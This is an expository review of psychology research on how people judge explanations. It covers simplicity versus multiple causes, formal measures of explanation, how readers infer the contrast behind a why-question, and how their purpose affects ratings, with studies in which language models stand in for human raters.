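Suppose there are three explanations of Viewify's decline: a new rival, a secret change to the recommendations, and boredom. Readers choose the rival over the secret change in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the rival's score should be 1.10 higher. They choose the secret change over boredom in 12 of 18 comparisons, which is odds of 2 to 1 and a difference of 0.69. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set boredom at 0. The secret change then gets 0.69 and the rival 1.79.

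Nobody has compared the rival with boredom yet, but the scores predict that the rival would win with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If readers do compare the two and the rival wins less often, no set of scores will match all three results exactly. The computer then finds the scores that make all the choices most probable.

Pooling the results like this makes three comparisons per pair enough to be useful. Each explanation took part in about 56 comparisons, and its score depends on all of them. If the odds were estimated from one pair alone, an explanation that won all three comparisons would have infinite odds of beating the other, which is absurd.

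The method has two limitations. The scores are relative, so the best of twenty bad explanations still gets the highest score. They also rate every explanation on a single scale from worse to better. If some readers want a purpose and others a mechanism, an explanation that half of them love can get the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

### Putting a language model in the readers' place

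Kedrick and colleagues needed scores for hundreds more explanations, so they tested whether GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI language model, could make the choices in place of people. They gave it pairs of the original explanations, calculated scores from its choices in the same way, and compared them with the scores from people.

| What the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose | Correlation with human scores |
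|---|---|
| The better explanation | .86 |
| The more likely explanation | .78 |
| The more satisfying explanation | .66 |

People had been asked which explanation was more *satisfying*. Oddly, GPT-3.5 agreed with them least when asked the same question, and most when asked which explanation was better. The change of wording raised the agreement, measured as variation accounted for, from about 44% to 74%. It isn't obvious why the wording matters so much, but the result means that one can't assume a model will treat a word as human raters do.

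The researchers also split the human choices into two halves and calculated scores from each. The two sets of scores correlated at .86, the same as GPT-3.5's correlation with people. This comparison slightly favors GPT-3.5, because scores based on half the choices are noisier. By a standard formula, two full-sized sets of human choices would correlate at about .92. The researchers also tried three wordings, and picking the best of three tends to inflate the result a little. Still, .86 is impressive for such an old model.

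GPT-3.5 was much worse at judging which explanations were alike. To measure how similar explanations were, the researchers gave it three at a time and asked which two were most similar. On 60 of these sets, its choice matched a human rater's 55% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On the 36 sets in which one pair was clearly closer than the others, they matched 65% of the time.

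### Copying a good explanation

In the second stage, 119 new people read each event and then two of the original explanations. The researchers varied whether the two were good or bad and whether they were alike. They then took the explanations away and gave people five minutes to write their own. People could reuse as much as they liked, and the best tenth of the answers earned a bonus, so they had a reason to borrow from a good explanation. Only two of the 357 answers included an explanation copied word for word.

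People stayed closer to good explanations than to bad ones. They stayed closer still when the other explanation was much worse and very different. The researchers call this the *strawman effect*. After seeing a bad explanation of a very different sort, people seem to conclude that there is little point in looking elsewhere, even though a much better explanation of that sort may exist.

When both explanations were good but different, people tended to move away from the stronger one. Some may have copied the other, but for one such pair, shown to 18 people, most answers didn't closely resemble either. The researchers think people were combining the two explanations.

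The average quality score rose from 50 for the original explanations to 56 for the new ones, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant (standard errors 3 and 1). The quality of the two explanations people had read and the distance between them together accounted for just 3% of the variation in the scores of the explanations they wrote. Reading a better top explanation helped somewhat, but a better *second* explanation went with worse answers, which the researchers had not expected.

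Kedrick and colleagues conclude that people imitate good explanations but that the imitations often fall short. Some shortfall was likely anyway, because an explanation ranked near the top of twenty probably got there partly by chance, and a copy of it can't count on the same chance. The new scores also came from GPT-3.5's choices, not people's, so they are reliable only if GPT-3.5's agreement with human readers extends to explanations that the researchers had not checked.

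But the conclusion is plausible, and the researchers suspect it won't surprise teachers. A student can recognise a good explanation and try to repeat it, yet leave out the step that made it work. The researchers suggest that seeing a good example may even make students more passive, so they lose the benefit of working out an explanation for themselves.

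## Whether simpler explanations are better

Reddit answers that named more root causes got better ratings, which goes against Occam's principle. This also seems to contradict a well-known series of experiments in which people preferred explanations with fewer causes. Both findings may well be right, because the researchers set people different tasks.

In 1993 the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl, who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People thought pregnancy was a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, stopping exercise and a virus. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that people might have preferred pregnancy because it was more probable, not because it was simpler, since three independent problems are unlikely to coincide. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked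 people how probable each condition was, and the product of the three probabilities was always lower than the probability of the simple explanation.

### An alien with two symptoms

Lombrozo invented diseases to separate simplicity from probability. Students played a doctor whose alien patient had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels, a Humel infection always causes purple spots, and nothing else causes either symptom. The students chose the most satisfying explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs of diseases.

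When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone over the other two diseases together. But they may have assumed that all three were equally common, which would make one disease more likely than two.

Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how many of the 750 aliens on Zorg had each disease. The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50 aliens, and she varied the other two. If those affect 197 and 190 aliens, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other, about 50 aliens have both (197 × 190 ÷ 750). The two explanations are then equally likely. Each student saw one of eight sets of numbers, including these five:

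| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Odds of one disease against two | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 9 to 10 | 89% |
| 250 and 220 | 2 to 3 | 61% |
| 268 and 280 | 1 to 2 | 67% |
| 610 and 620 | 1 to 10 | 39% |

The frequencies clearly influenced the students' choices, but over a third still chose one disease when two were ten times as likely. Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices and found that, as a group, the students behaved as if they had started out believing that one disease was about four times as likely as two (95% interval 2.3 to 6), and had then taken the frequencies into account about as much as they should have.

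In her 2016 review, Lombrozo puts the result more strongly, saying that most people chose two diseases only once they were ten times as likely as one. That is true of the ratios she tested, but she tested none between three and ten. On her fitted curve, half of people choose two diseases when they are about five times as likely as one.

Poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the students' choices. On a separate problem, 69% correctly multiplied two probabilities, but they were hardly more likely than the other students to choose two diseases. About half of all the students said they had based their choice on probability, so many of them probably misjudged how often the two diseases occur together.

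In another experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for students. When the odds were 2 to 3, telling them that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases lowered the share choosing one disease from 61% to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving the number, lowered it only to 46%, a drop that could be due to chance. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they haven't worked out.

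A later series of experiments with 2,820 people had similar results. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, people preferred simple explanations when they had no statistics about the causes, but this preference often shrank or reversed when statistics were available. They judged methods for producing an outcome in much the same way. The preference for simple explanations may therefore be part of a general preference for efficient methods.

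Choosing a simple explanation can also distort people's memory of the evidence. In one of Lombrozo's experiments, students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, and later estimated how common the diseases were. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the one-disease explanation, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the other students estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. These groups were small, but the students made no such error about the other two diseases.

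An explanation's simplicity can be measured by counting all its causes or only the ones it leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient is losing weight and feels tired. One explanation is that she has a poor appetite and insomnia. Another is that depression caused the poor appetite and insomnia, which caused the symptoms. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only depression unexplained, while the first leaves both its causes unexplained. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compared the two measures and found that people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes but showed no preference for fewer causes overall.

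This makes the conflict with the Reddit results harder to dismiss, because the Reddit researchers' root causes were unexplained causes too.

### Joining two explanations

The Reddit ratings provided only correlational evidence, so the same researchers also ran an experiment. For each of six questions, such as why China's population was still growing after 35 years of a one-child policy, they prepared two explanations, A and B, with different causes. For China, A said that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. B said that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third explanation combined A and B.

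Ninety people each read one explanation for each of six questions and rated its quality on a 7-point scale. For every question, the joined explanation scored higher than the average of the single ones. Seventy-five of the 90 people gave higher average ratings to the joined explanations they read than to the single ones.

A stricter test compares the joined explanation with the better of the two single ones. The joined explanation was clearly better for three questions, and its advantage narrowly missed statistical significance for a fourth. For the other two, about plague and vaccines, the difference was small enough to be chance. The joined explanation never did worse, so adding causes did no detectable harm.

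The experiment doesn't show that the extra causes did the work, though. A joined explanation was also about twice as long, and people rated it as more detailed for every question. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same number of words to A without adding a cause, but they did not. (Length can bias automated scoring as well.)

The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that people may simply have learned that events like these have several causes. Participants did expect several. Before reading each explanation, they rated how many causes a good answer should include on a scale from 1 (only one) to 7 (many), and the averages ranged from 3.8 to 5.7. But most of the joined explanations went beyond what participants had expected and still got high ratings.

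### Two different probabilities

The Reddit researchers proposed that people want an explanation to make what it explains seem inevitable. This would account for why extra causes helped in their study but not in the Zorg study.

Suppose an effect can have two causes, A and B, which work independently. A alone produces the effect with probability 0.6, and B alone with probability 0.5. When both are present, the effect is absent only if both causes fail, so the probability of the effect is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Adding B to an explanation that already includes A therefore raises the probability of the effect from 0.6 to 0.8.

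Now suppose we don't know which causes were present. A has a prior probability of 0.3, meaning there is a 30% chance that it is present before we know anything about the effect, and B has a prior probability of 0.2. The chance that both are present is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If nothing else can produce the effect, the possibilities are as follows.

| Causes present | Prior probability | Chance of producing the effect | Probability once we know the effect happened |
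|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.24 | 0.6 | 55% |
| B only | 0.14 | 0.5 | 27% |
| A and B | 0.06 | 0.8 | 18% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, divided by the sum of the three products, 0.262. The best guess about which causes were present is A only. But if we already accept that both were present, the probability of the effect is 0.8, so the longer explanation then accounts for the effect better.

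The students in Lombrozo's study had to work out which diseases Treda had. Each disease always caused its symptoms, so one disease could explain Treda's symptoms as well as two could, and adding a second only made the explanation less likely to be true. The people rating online explanations could instead take the causes as given and ask whether they were enough to account for the effect.

This is a problem if some of the causes are false. One of the China explanations cited a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy took effect. A reader who doesn't check each cause may rate an answer higher for including a false one.

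Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people consider both an explanation's prior probability and its fit to the evidence, but seldom calculate either. Instead, people take fewer causes as a sign of high prior probability and more causes as a sign of good fit.

Their example is a plane crash. If each kind of mechanical failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a failed landing system is 1,000 times as likely as failures of both the wings and the engine. But suppose witnesses also saw black smoke coming from the engine. If a failed landing system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing both the crash and the smoke, and the other two failures together are certain to cause them, the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the two failures.

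Johnson and his colleagues report direct evidence for both rules of thumb. They also found that people prefer simple explanations more strongly when causes always produce their effects, as on Zorg, than when causes only sometimes do. The preference was also stronger for physical systems than for social ones. The Reddit questions were mostly about social matters, so we would expect the preference to be weak there.

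Other experiments also suggest that the structure of the problem matters. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that, among 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes for two separate effects, as in the alien task. The preference was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed with a third structure.

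Another difference is that "Morad's disease" names a cause without saying how it makes minttels sore, whereas answers on a forum usually describe how a cause works. In five experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that people's preference for fewer causes is weaker when explanations include these mechanisms. They suggest that an explanation with several causes has room for more mechanisms, which gives people a greater sense of understanding.

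Naming every cause is not always the best explanation, even when all the causes are known. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, give the example of someone who gets a stomachache after eating cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie. "Because I ate the entire dessert plate" may be a better explanation than naming the cake or the pie alone. But if this person eats chocolate cake at every meal and almost never has pie, "because I ate the blueberry pie" may be better. In the paper's experiments, people's judgements of a combination of causes depended partly on how probable the events had been beforehand, and were not simply a combination of their judgements of the single causes.

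People may also misjudge what a short explanation leaves out. In the table above, "A only" has a probability of 55%, but "A, and perhaps B as well" has 73%, because it covers two of the rows. *Inside Ockham's Razor* examines whether people confuse the two. In three studies with 982 people, summarised by Neuroscience News, participants compared explanations in which the absent causes were stated explicitly. They tended to ignore the absences, which can make a simple explanation look more probable than it is.

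### Formal measures of a good explanation

Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for picking the best explanation when the causes and their probabilities are known. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, tested four of them:

- **Most Probable Explanation** picks the full set of causes, present and absent, that is most probable given the effect.
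- **Explanation Tree** adds one cause at a time, starting with whichever tells us most about the other unknowns, and then ranks the results by their probability given the effect.
- **Most Relevant Explanation** takes the chance of the effect under one explanation and divides it by the sum of its chances under all the others.
- **Causal Explanation Tree** considers how much more probable the effect would become if someone *made* the causes happen.

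The most probable explanation can differ from the most relevant one. In the example with A and B, the most probable explanation is A alone. But if the three rows of the table are the only candidates, the most relevant explanation is A and B together, which scores 0.8 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.73, while A alone scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.46.

The researchers taught people about a small system of causes and asked them to write the single best explanation of an event. In one system, a genetic risk and a missed vaccination could lead to a disease. In the other, a fever occurred only if the patient had two proteins. Disease A produced both proteins, disease B produced one, and diseases C and D each produced the other protein. Some people read a version of the same problem about lake ecology. The researchers excluded people who failed reading checks, which left 109.

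The table shows how well each formula's ranking of the explanations matched how often people wrote them.

| Formula | Vaccination system | Fever system |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Explanation Tree | .93 | .22 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | .83 | .20 |
| Most Probable Explanation | .32 | −.06 |
| Explanation Tree | .17 | .08 |

The two formulas that rank explanations by their probability given the effect did worst. When another 165 people rated ready-made explanations instead of writing their own, Causal Explanation Tree and Most Relevant Explanation again matched their judgements best. People evidently judge an explanation by more than how likely it is to be true.

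None of the formulas did well on the fever system, where even the best correlation just missed significance. In that system, 43% of people named diseases B and C together and 40% named A. The pair was less probable and more complex than A, so neither simplicity nor probability explains why so many people chose it. None of the formulas counted causes directly.

In her review, Lombrozo describes another measure, called *explanatory power*. For an explanation *h* and an explanandum *t*, it is

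(P(*h* | *t*) − P(*h* | not *t*)) ÷ (P(*h* | *t*) + P(*h* | not *t*)),

where P(*h* | *t*) is the probability of the explanation given that the explanandum happened. The measure is high when an explanation is much more probable if the explanandum happened than if it didn't. In the example, A and B together score 0.84 and A only scores 0.62, even though A only is three times as probable. Lombrozo reports that this measure matched people's judgements better than its rivals in a simple task involving probabilities.

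### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, offer a different way to reconcile the findings. They argue that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. On this account, people want a simple explanation for Treda's two symptoms and a complicated one for the growth of China's population.

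They tested this with short stories about a company, a university, a baseball team and an employee. In the simple version of the university story, Friedman University was having a great year and had just entered a list of the top twenty. The complex version added that 90% of its graduating students had jobs or places at graduate school, and that the new students had excellent grades.

In the first study, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, on a 9-point scale. The average was 5.59 for complex stories and 4.95 for simple ones, a fairly small difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

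In the second study, 201 people wrote explanations themselves. Raters judged the explanations of complex stories to be about half a point more complex on a 10-point scale than those of simpler stories. They were also a little longer, averaging 31 words against 26, but named practically the same number of causes (1.29 against 1.26). The writers mostly said more about each cause instead of adding new ones.

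The third study is the most relevant because 523 new people rated how satisfying these explanations were. For each extra point of complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points on a 9-point scale for complex stories and by 0.24 points for simple ones. So people preferred more complex explanations even for simple events, but less strongly.

The last study addressed the worry that longer stories merely lead people to expect longer explanations. Every story had two details, which were both good news, both bad news, or one of each. The 253 participants thought that the mixed stories needed more complex explanations than the others, again by about half a point (5.67 against 5.15).

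These studies support complexity matching as a modest influence, but they don't resolve the conflict with Lombrozo's results. Matching should make people prefer simple explanations of simple events, but they showed no such preference in the only study where they rated explanations. The complexity in that study also came from elaboration, whereas Lombrozo varied the number of causes. And because people had written the explanations freely, the more complex ones may also have been better in other ways.

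Lim and Oppenheimer also had a new group of people rate the complexity of the questions from the experiment on joined explanations. The original participants had wanted more complex answers to the questions that this group rated as more complex. This fits Lim and Oppenheimer's idea, though there were only six questions.

Lim and Oppenheimer don't know why people prefer explanations that match the complexity of the event. People may be trading off how probable an explanation is beforehand against how well it fits, since a complicated event may have no simple explanation that accounts for all of it. People did regard simple explanations as more probable and complex ones as better at accounting for events. But when Lim and Oppenheimer tested the trade-off directly, they could not interpret the results.

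### Detail without extra causes

The joined explanations had both more causes and more detail. Bechlivanidis and colleagues varied the detail but kept the causes the same, to test whether people like detail for its own sake. People read about an event, such as a landslide, and rated three explanations of it.

The *abstract* explanation listed fine sandy soil, sparse vegetation and a steep slope as the causes. The *concrete* one described the same causes with measurements, giving sand particles 2/64 of an inch across, vegetation covering 13% of the hill and a slope of 37 degrees. A third explanation added irrelevant facts to the concrete one, including that the sand was light brown, the vegetation was inedible and the hill was five miles from a lilac festival.

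People preferred the concrete explanation to the abstract one, and they did not mark down the one with irrelevant facts. This conflicts with the view of the philosophers Alan Garfinkel and Michael Strevens, who argue that a good explanation should leave out whatever made no difference to the outcome. By that standard, an explanation of the landslide should omit the exact angle of the slope, since the landslide would still have happened at 38 degrees, and should not mention whether the plants were edible.

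The preference has a limit. In another scenario, a teacher had breathing problems because the air in his school contained a very high level of carbon dioxide, 3,000 parts per million. People did not prefer the explanation that gave only the number. A reader who doesn't know the normal level can't tell from the number that there was too much carbon dioxide, which is what explains the illness. People also rated explanations lower when they were too technical, so sounding expert probably wasn't the only reason the concrete ones did well.

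People seem to keep explanations simpler when they put them together themselves. In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* (2026), participants defended a claim against counterarguments, using a set of arguments that included one unrelated to the topic. They chose sufficient and compact sets of arguments more often than expected under two chance-like baselines, though the researchers advise caution in interpreting this as a preference.

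People don't always choose the amount of information that helps them most. *Less is more* (2023) compared how well people made everyday decisions, such as those about health or money, when given a simplified causal model, a complex one or no information. They made the best decisions with the simplified model, even when they had chosen something else.

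## How the question and the asker's purpose change the best answer

People who rate explanations in experiments have seldom asked the question themselves. In daily life, someone who asks why something happened usually has a contrast in mind, and often a use for the answer. Both can change which of several true answers is best.

### Working out what the asker meant

Askers rarely state the foil, so the person answering has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg compared three accounts of how people do this. People might take the foil to be the outcome that seemed most likely before the event, the alternative most similar to what happened, or the alternative that seems, in hindsight, most likely to have happened instead.

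Their 15 short scenes, or vignettes, were three versions each of five scenarios, and 200 people in four groups judged all of them. One group picked the foil, and the researchers told them to assume that the asker knew the same facts as they did. The other three groups each answered one of the questions below.

| Question for the group | How well its choices predict the foil (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| What could have happened instead? | .67 |
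| What is closest to what happened? | .37 |
| What could happen next? (outcome still unknown) | .33 |

Hindsight predicted the foil best, by a wide margin. When the researchers modelled individual choices instead of percentages, prior expectation did worse than giving the three options equal probability.

The open-window scenario suggests why. In one version the room is hot, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. A reader who doesn't yet know what happened might expect Frank to do something, or someone to turn on the air conditioning. Instead, Sally opens the window. She may have been hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favor, so it is no longer surprising that she acted, but it is odd that she chose the less effective method. The likely foil is therefore that Sally turned on the air conditioning, and "because Frank was hot" would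 not explain why she opened the window instead.

This is the researchers' own reading of the scene. Participants only picked an option and did not give reasons.

The hindsight question also resembles the question about the foil. Both groups knew the outcome and had to pick an alternative to it, which probably accounts for some of the agreement between their answers. It can't account for all of it, because the group that judged closeness also knew the outcome, and its judgments predicted the foil much less well.

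All the questions were about why a person did something, so the results may not extend to general questions such as why the sun is yellow, and they don't cover questions that begin with "how" or "what". The researchers also supplied the possible foils and used written questions, whereas in speech the stress often shows which foil the speaker means. In "Why did Adam eat the apple?", stressing "Adam" contrasts him with other people, while stressing "apple" contrasts it with other food.

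### Language models and the missing foil

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and two much smaller models from Mistral AI and Alibaba. Each model answered every question 50 times, giving a single letter and no reasoning.

| Model | Vignettes where it matched people's most common foil | How well its own hindsight choices predict its foils (*R*²) |
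|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | .31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | .37 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | .16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | .03 |

Random guessing would match about 5 of 15, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The two large ones did fairly well, but their foils were only loosely related to their own picks for what could have happened instead. The corresponding figure for people was .67.

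The researchers also compared the full spread of answers using cross-entropy, which penalises a model for rarely giving an answer that many people gave. Lower scores are better. One half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half. Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75, and the small models did worse than both.

These scores make the models look worse than they are. A program that chose evenly among the three options would score 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), better than all four models, even though Llama usually picked people's favorite. The likely reason is that the models gave nearly the same answer every time while people were divided. A model that matches the majority but rarely gives the minority's answer can score worse on this measure than one that chooses at random.

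Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who put why-questions to a chatbot may need to state the foil. The evidence is limited, because none of the four models tested is current, and none could reason before answering or ask what the user meant. But the advice is easy to follow, since "Why did Sally open the window rather than turn on the air conditioning?" is only a few words longer than "Why did Sally open the window?"

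### What the reader will do with the answer

Even when the foil is clear, people may need different answers. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagined several people giving different explanations of the same road death, all of which could be right. A doctor blames bleeding, a lawyer blames the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder blames a faulty brake, and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the bend.

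Vasilyeva and colleagues tested whether a reader's purpose affects ratings of explanations when the question and the facts stay the same. They used the invented living things and artifacts described earlier, such as the glenta, the microorganism that rises to the sea's surface by day. Before rating explanations, most participants learned that they would also have to make predictions about new items. Some would predict from an item's category (is it a glenta?), some from its causes (does it have light-seeking receptors?) and some from its functions (does it need to replenish its oxygen?). The table gives the average ratings on the 9-point scale.

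| Explanation | Predicting from category | Predicting from causes | Predicting from functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | **4.03** | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Mechanistic | 7.46 | **7.44** | 6.64 |
| Functional | 7.27 | 6.57 | **7.49** |

Bold figures are for explanations that suited the task. Each kind of explanation scored significantly higher with the task it suited than on average with the other two.

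However, mechanistic explanations scored just as well when people were predicting from categories as from causes, and scored lower only when people were thinking about functions. Similarly, most of the drop in ratings for functional explanations occurred when people were thinking about causes. So part of the effect seems to be that the wrong purpose makes a good explanation less appealing. In all three experiments, people who rated mechanistic explanations highly tended to rate functional ones slightly lower.

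In a second experiment, with 496 people, the researchers stated the foil, which ruled out the possibility that the task had simply changed the foil people imagined. They asked, for example, why a refrigerator gets colder when food is close to spoiling, *rather than staying at the same temperature*. Participants played a museum assistant who had to work out how to group new objects, what produced their features, or what the features were for. Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.29 among people looking for causes and 6.19 among people looking for functions. Functional explanations averaged 6.90 among people looking for causes and 7.52 among people looking for functions. Formal explanations showed a similar pattern, but the difference could have been due to chance. The results exclude another 317 people who failed a memory check, so they describe fairly attentive readers.

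The third experiment tested whether people prefer information because it is useful or only because they have been paying attention to it. The 246 participants, including those in the comparison groups, learned about eight artifacts. Some played a guessing game in which they guessed whether a hidden refrigerator lowered its temperature. They could first ask either about its sensor (a cause) or about whether it kept food fresh (a function), and they learned from feedback which kind of clue led to more correct guesses. Others played a shopping game that drew their attention to causes or functions without making either useful.

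Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.97 when people had learned from the guessing game that causes were useful, and 6.78 when they had learned that functions were. The averages for functional explanations were nearly the same (5.95 and 6.13). The shopping game had no detectable effect on either kind, even though it directed people's attention more successfully than the guessing game did. This suggests that usefulness matters more than attention, but the difference between the two games was only borderline significant (*p* = .098).

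The researchers also had some people rate explanations without a task. According to the supplementary material, *Contextual Utility Affects Explanation Evaluation*, comparisons with this group were inconsistent, with a suitable task sometimes raising ratings and an unsuitable one sometimes lowering them. After the museum task, participants also judged how likely some new explanations were to be true, and their task made no detectable difference. The researchers are cautious about this result because the effect of the task may have worn off by then.

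The effects of purpose were modest, at most a little over a point on the 9-point scale. Formal explanations scored well below mechanistic and functional ones whatever people were going to do next. But mechanistic and functional explanations scored so closely that a small shift could reverse their order, as happened in the first two experiments. Knowing what a reader wants is therefore most useful for choosing between answers that are already good. These experiments only used why-questions about a single feature of a thing.

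### Patterns and mechanisms

Readers often don't know what they will use an explanation for, so an answer with many possible uses would be a good choice. There is some evidence that explaining a mechanism helps in this way.

In the nineteenth century, Dr. Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that about 10% of women who gave birth in the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died of childbed fever, compared with less than 4% in the Second Clinic. Women begged to go to the Second Clinic. They had good reason to think something about the First Clinic was causing the deaths, but nobody could explain what. Semmelweis found that doctors in the First Clinic went from autopsies to deliveries with matter from the corpses on their hands, while the midwives in the Second Clinic did no autopsies. Once he knew the mechanism, he could tell that washing hands would save lives and that moving the same doctors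 to another building would not.

*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022) uses this story to introduce five experiments with 1,730 people. *Covariation* is how closely a cause and an effect go together. The researchers measured it as how often the effect occurs with the cause minus how often it occurs without it. If the effect occurs in 75% of people with the cause and 25% of people without it, the covariation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

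The researchers invented relationships that nobody would have an opinion about. In one, participants saw survey results from 160 people living on a coast, showing how many were raising twins and how many had noticed an approaching tsunami early. Some also read about a possible mechanism, which was that parents of twins spend their days looking at two very similar things, so they get better at spotting small differences, including subtle signs of a tsunami.

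Some people then rated how strongly raising twins *causes* early detection. Others rated the *explanation* that a resident called AJ noticed the tsunami early because AJ is raising twins. The next table shows how many points higher each rating was, on a 9-point scale, with perfect covariation than with none, and with a full mechanism than with none. Experiment 1b is missing because it included only a hint of a mechanism.

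| Experiment | Covariation: causal rating | Covariation: explanation rating | Mechanism: causal rating | Mechanism: explanation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 4.33 | 3.40 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 3.09 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 3 | not varied | not varied | 1.37 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 2.77 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Covariation always raised causal ratings more than explanation ratings, and a mechanism always raised explanation ratings more than causal ratings. The difference for mechanism in experiment 1a could be due to chance. So could the difference for covariation in experiment 4, though it only narrowly missed statistical significance. In that experiment, the researchers had made the wording of the questions as similar as possible.

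Covariation raised explanation ratings three to four times as much as a mechanism did, so this result doesn't show that people judging an explanation care more about the mechanism than about the evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to mechanisms, because going from no covariation to perfect covariation is a huge change and some of the mechanisms were rather far-fetched. But readers clearly wanted to know that the cause and the effect went together.

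Vasil and Lombrozo also tried telling people that a series of steps linked raising twins to noticing tsunamis, without saying what the steps were. This "pointer" to a mechanism raised explanation ratings by about half a point in two experiments and had no detectable effect in another. In experiment 3, where the researchers put the mechanism into the explanation itself, the pointer added 0.50 points and the full mechanism added 2.07.

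The last experiment tested what each kind of information is good for. Participants judged which of two people was more likely to notice a tsunami early. One of the two was either raising twins, as in the original example, or an expert at spotting forged paintings, which has nothing to do with twins but might train the same skill. Strong covariation made participants more willing to apply what they had read to another parent of twins (by 0.54 points on a 7-point scale), but not to the art expert. A mechanism made them more willing to apply it to both, by 0.88 points for the art expert and 0.30 for the parent.

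A reader who only wants to predict the next similar case can manage with a reliable pattern, but one who wants to apply the answer to a new situation needs a mechanism. The researchers suggest this is why explanation ratings are more sensitive to mechanisms. That is plausible, though they didn't show that individual readers value mechanisms because they expect to use them elsewhere. All the explanations were again answers to why-questions.

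### Which part should come first

Laypeople's answers to why-questions often include both a purpose and a mechanism, and either can make an answer more satisfying. A writer who includes both has to decide which to put first.

In *A Right Way to Explain?*, McCarthy and Keil (2022) asked 160 adults whether a teacher should begin by explaining what something is for or how it works. People strongly preferred starting with the function, for both machines and parts of animals or plants. Because they might have simply liked functions better, regardless of order, another 320 people each read or imagined one explanation containing both and rated the order on a scale from 1 to 100. Explanations with the function first scored about 18 points higher.

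McCarthy and Keil suspected that people want to hear a thing's function before its mechanism because of a more general preference for starting with the whole and working down. A thing's function relates it to something larger, while its mechanism involves its parts. In two further studies that mentioned neither functions nor mechanisms, people did prefer to hear about a whole before its parts, and about a part before the parts of that part.

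The researchers then tested which of the two preferences was stronger. People had no clear preference between first learning how the whole thing works and first learning what one part is for, but they wanted to learn how the whole thing works before learning what a part of a part is for. For a car, this would mean explaining how the car works before saying what a spark plug, which is part of the engine, is for.

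This finding also affects how to read other experiments in which people must choose between a functional and a mechanistic explanation. Those who pick the functional one may only want to hear it first.

Unlike most of the evidence on purpose, these studies cover explanations of what something is for and how it works, not answers to why-questions. They are useful for judging how-explanations, but the preferred order may not apply to a question such as "Why does a fridge hum?" The asker presumably already knows what a fridge is for, so starting with that would waste their time.

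The preferred order also doesn't seem to help people learn. In *Strong but wrong* (McCarthy, Courtney and Keil, 2024), 60 adults said teachers should begin with function, and most thought people typically have to learn it first. Other adults then read a short lesson that began with either function or mechanism, and answered six multiple-choice questions. Starting with function gave no detectable advantage. People who read the mechanism first did slightly better on the questions about mechanism, though this could be chance. With only about 32 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from either order.

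### A formula for usefulness

If explanations are better when they suit the listener's purpose, perhaps usefulness is what makes them good. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) develop this idea into a mathematical theory in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They treat an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener who has a decision to make, and they count it as good to the extent that it improves that decision.

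Their scoring rule, in slightly simplified notation, is

Goodness(*m*, *w*) = Σ π(*a* | *m*) *R*(*a*, *w*) − Σ π₀(*a*) *R*(*a*, *w*),

where both sums run over every action *a* open to the listener. Here *m* is the explanation and *w* is the true causal situation. *R*(*a*, *w*) is the reward for taking action *a* in that situation, π(*a* | *m*) is the chance that the listener takes it after hearing the explanation, and π₀(*a*) is the chance that they would have taken it anyway. The score is positive if the explanation helps, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it does harm.

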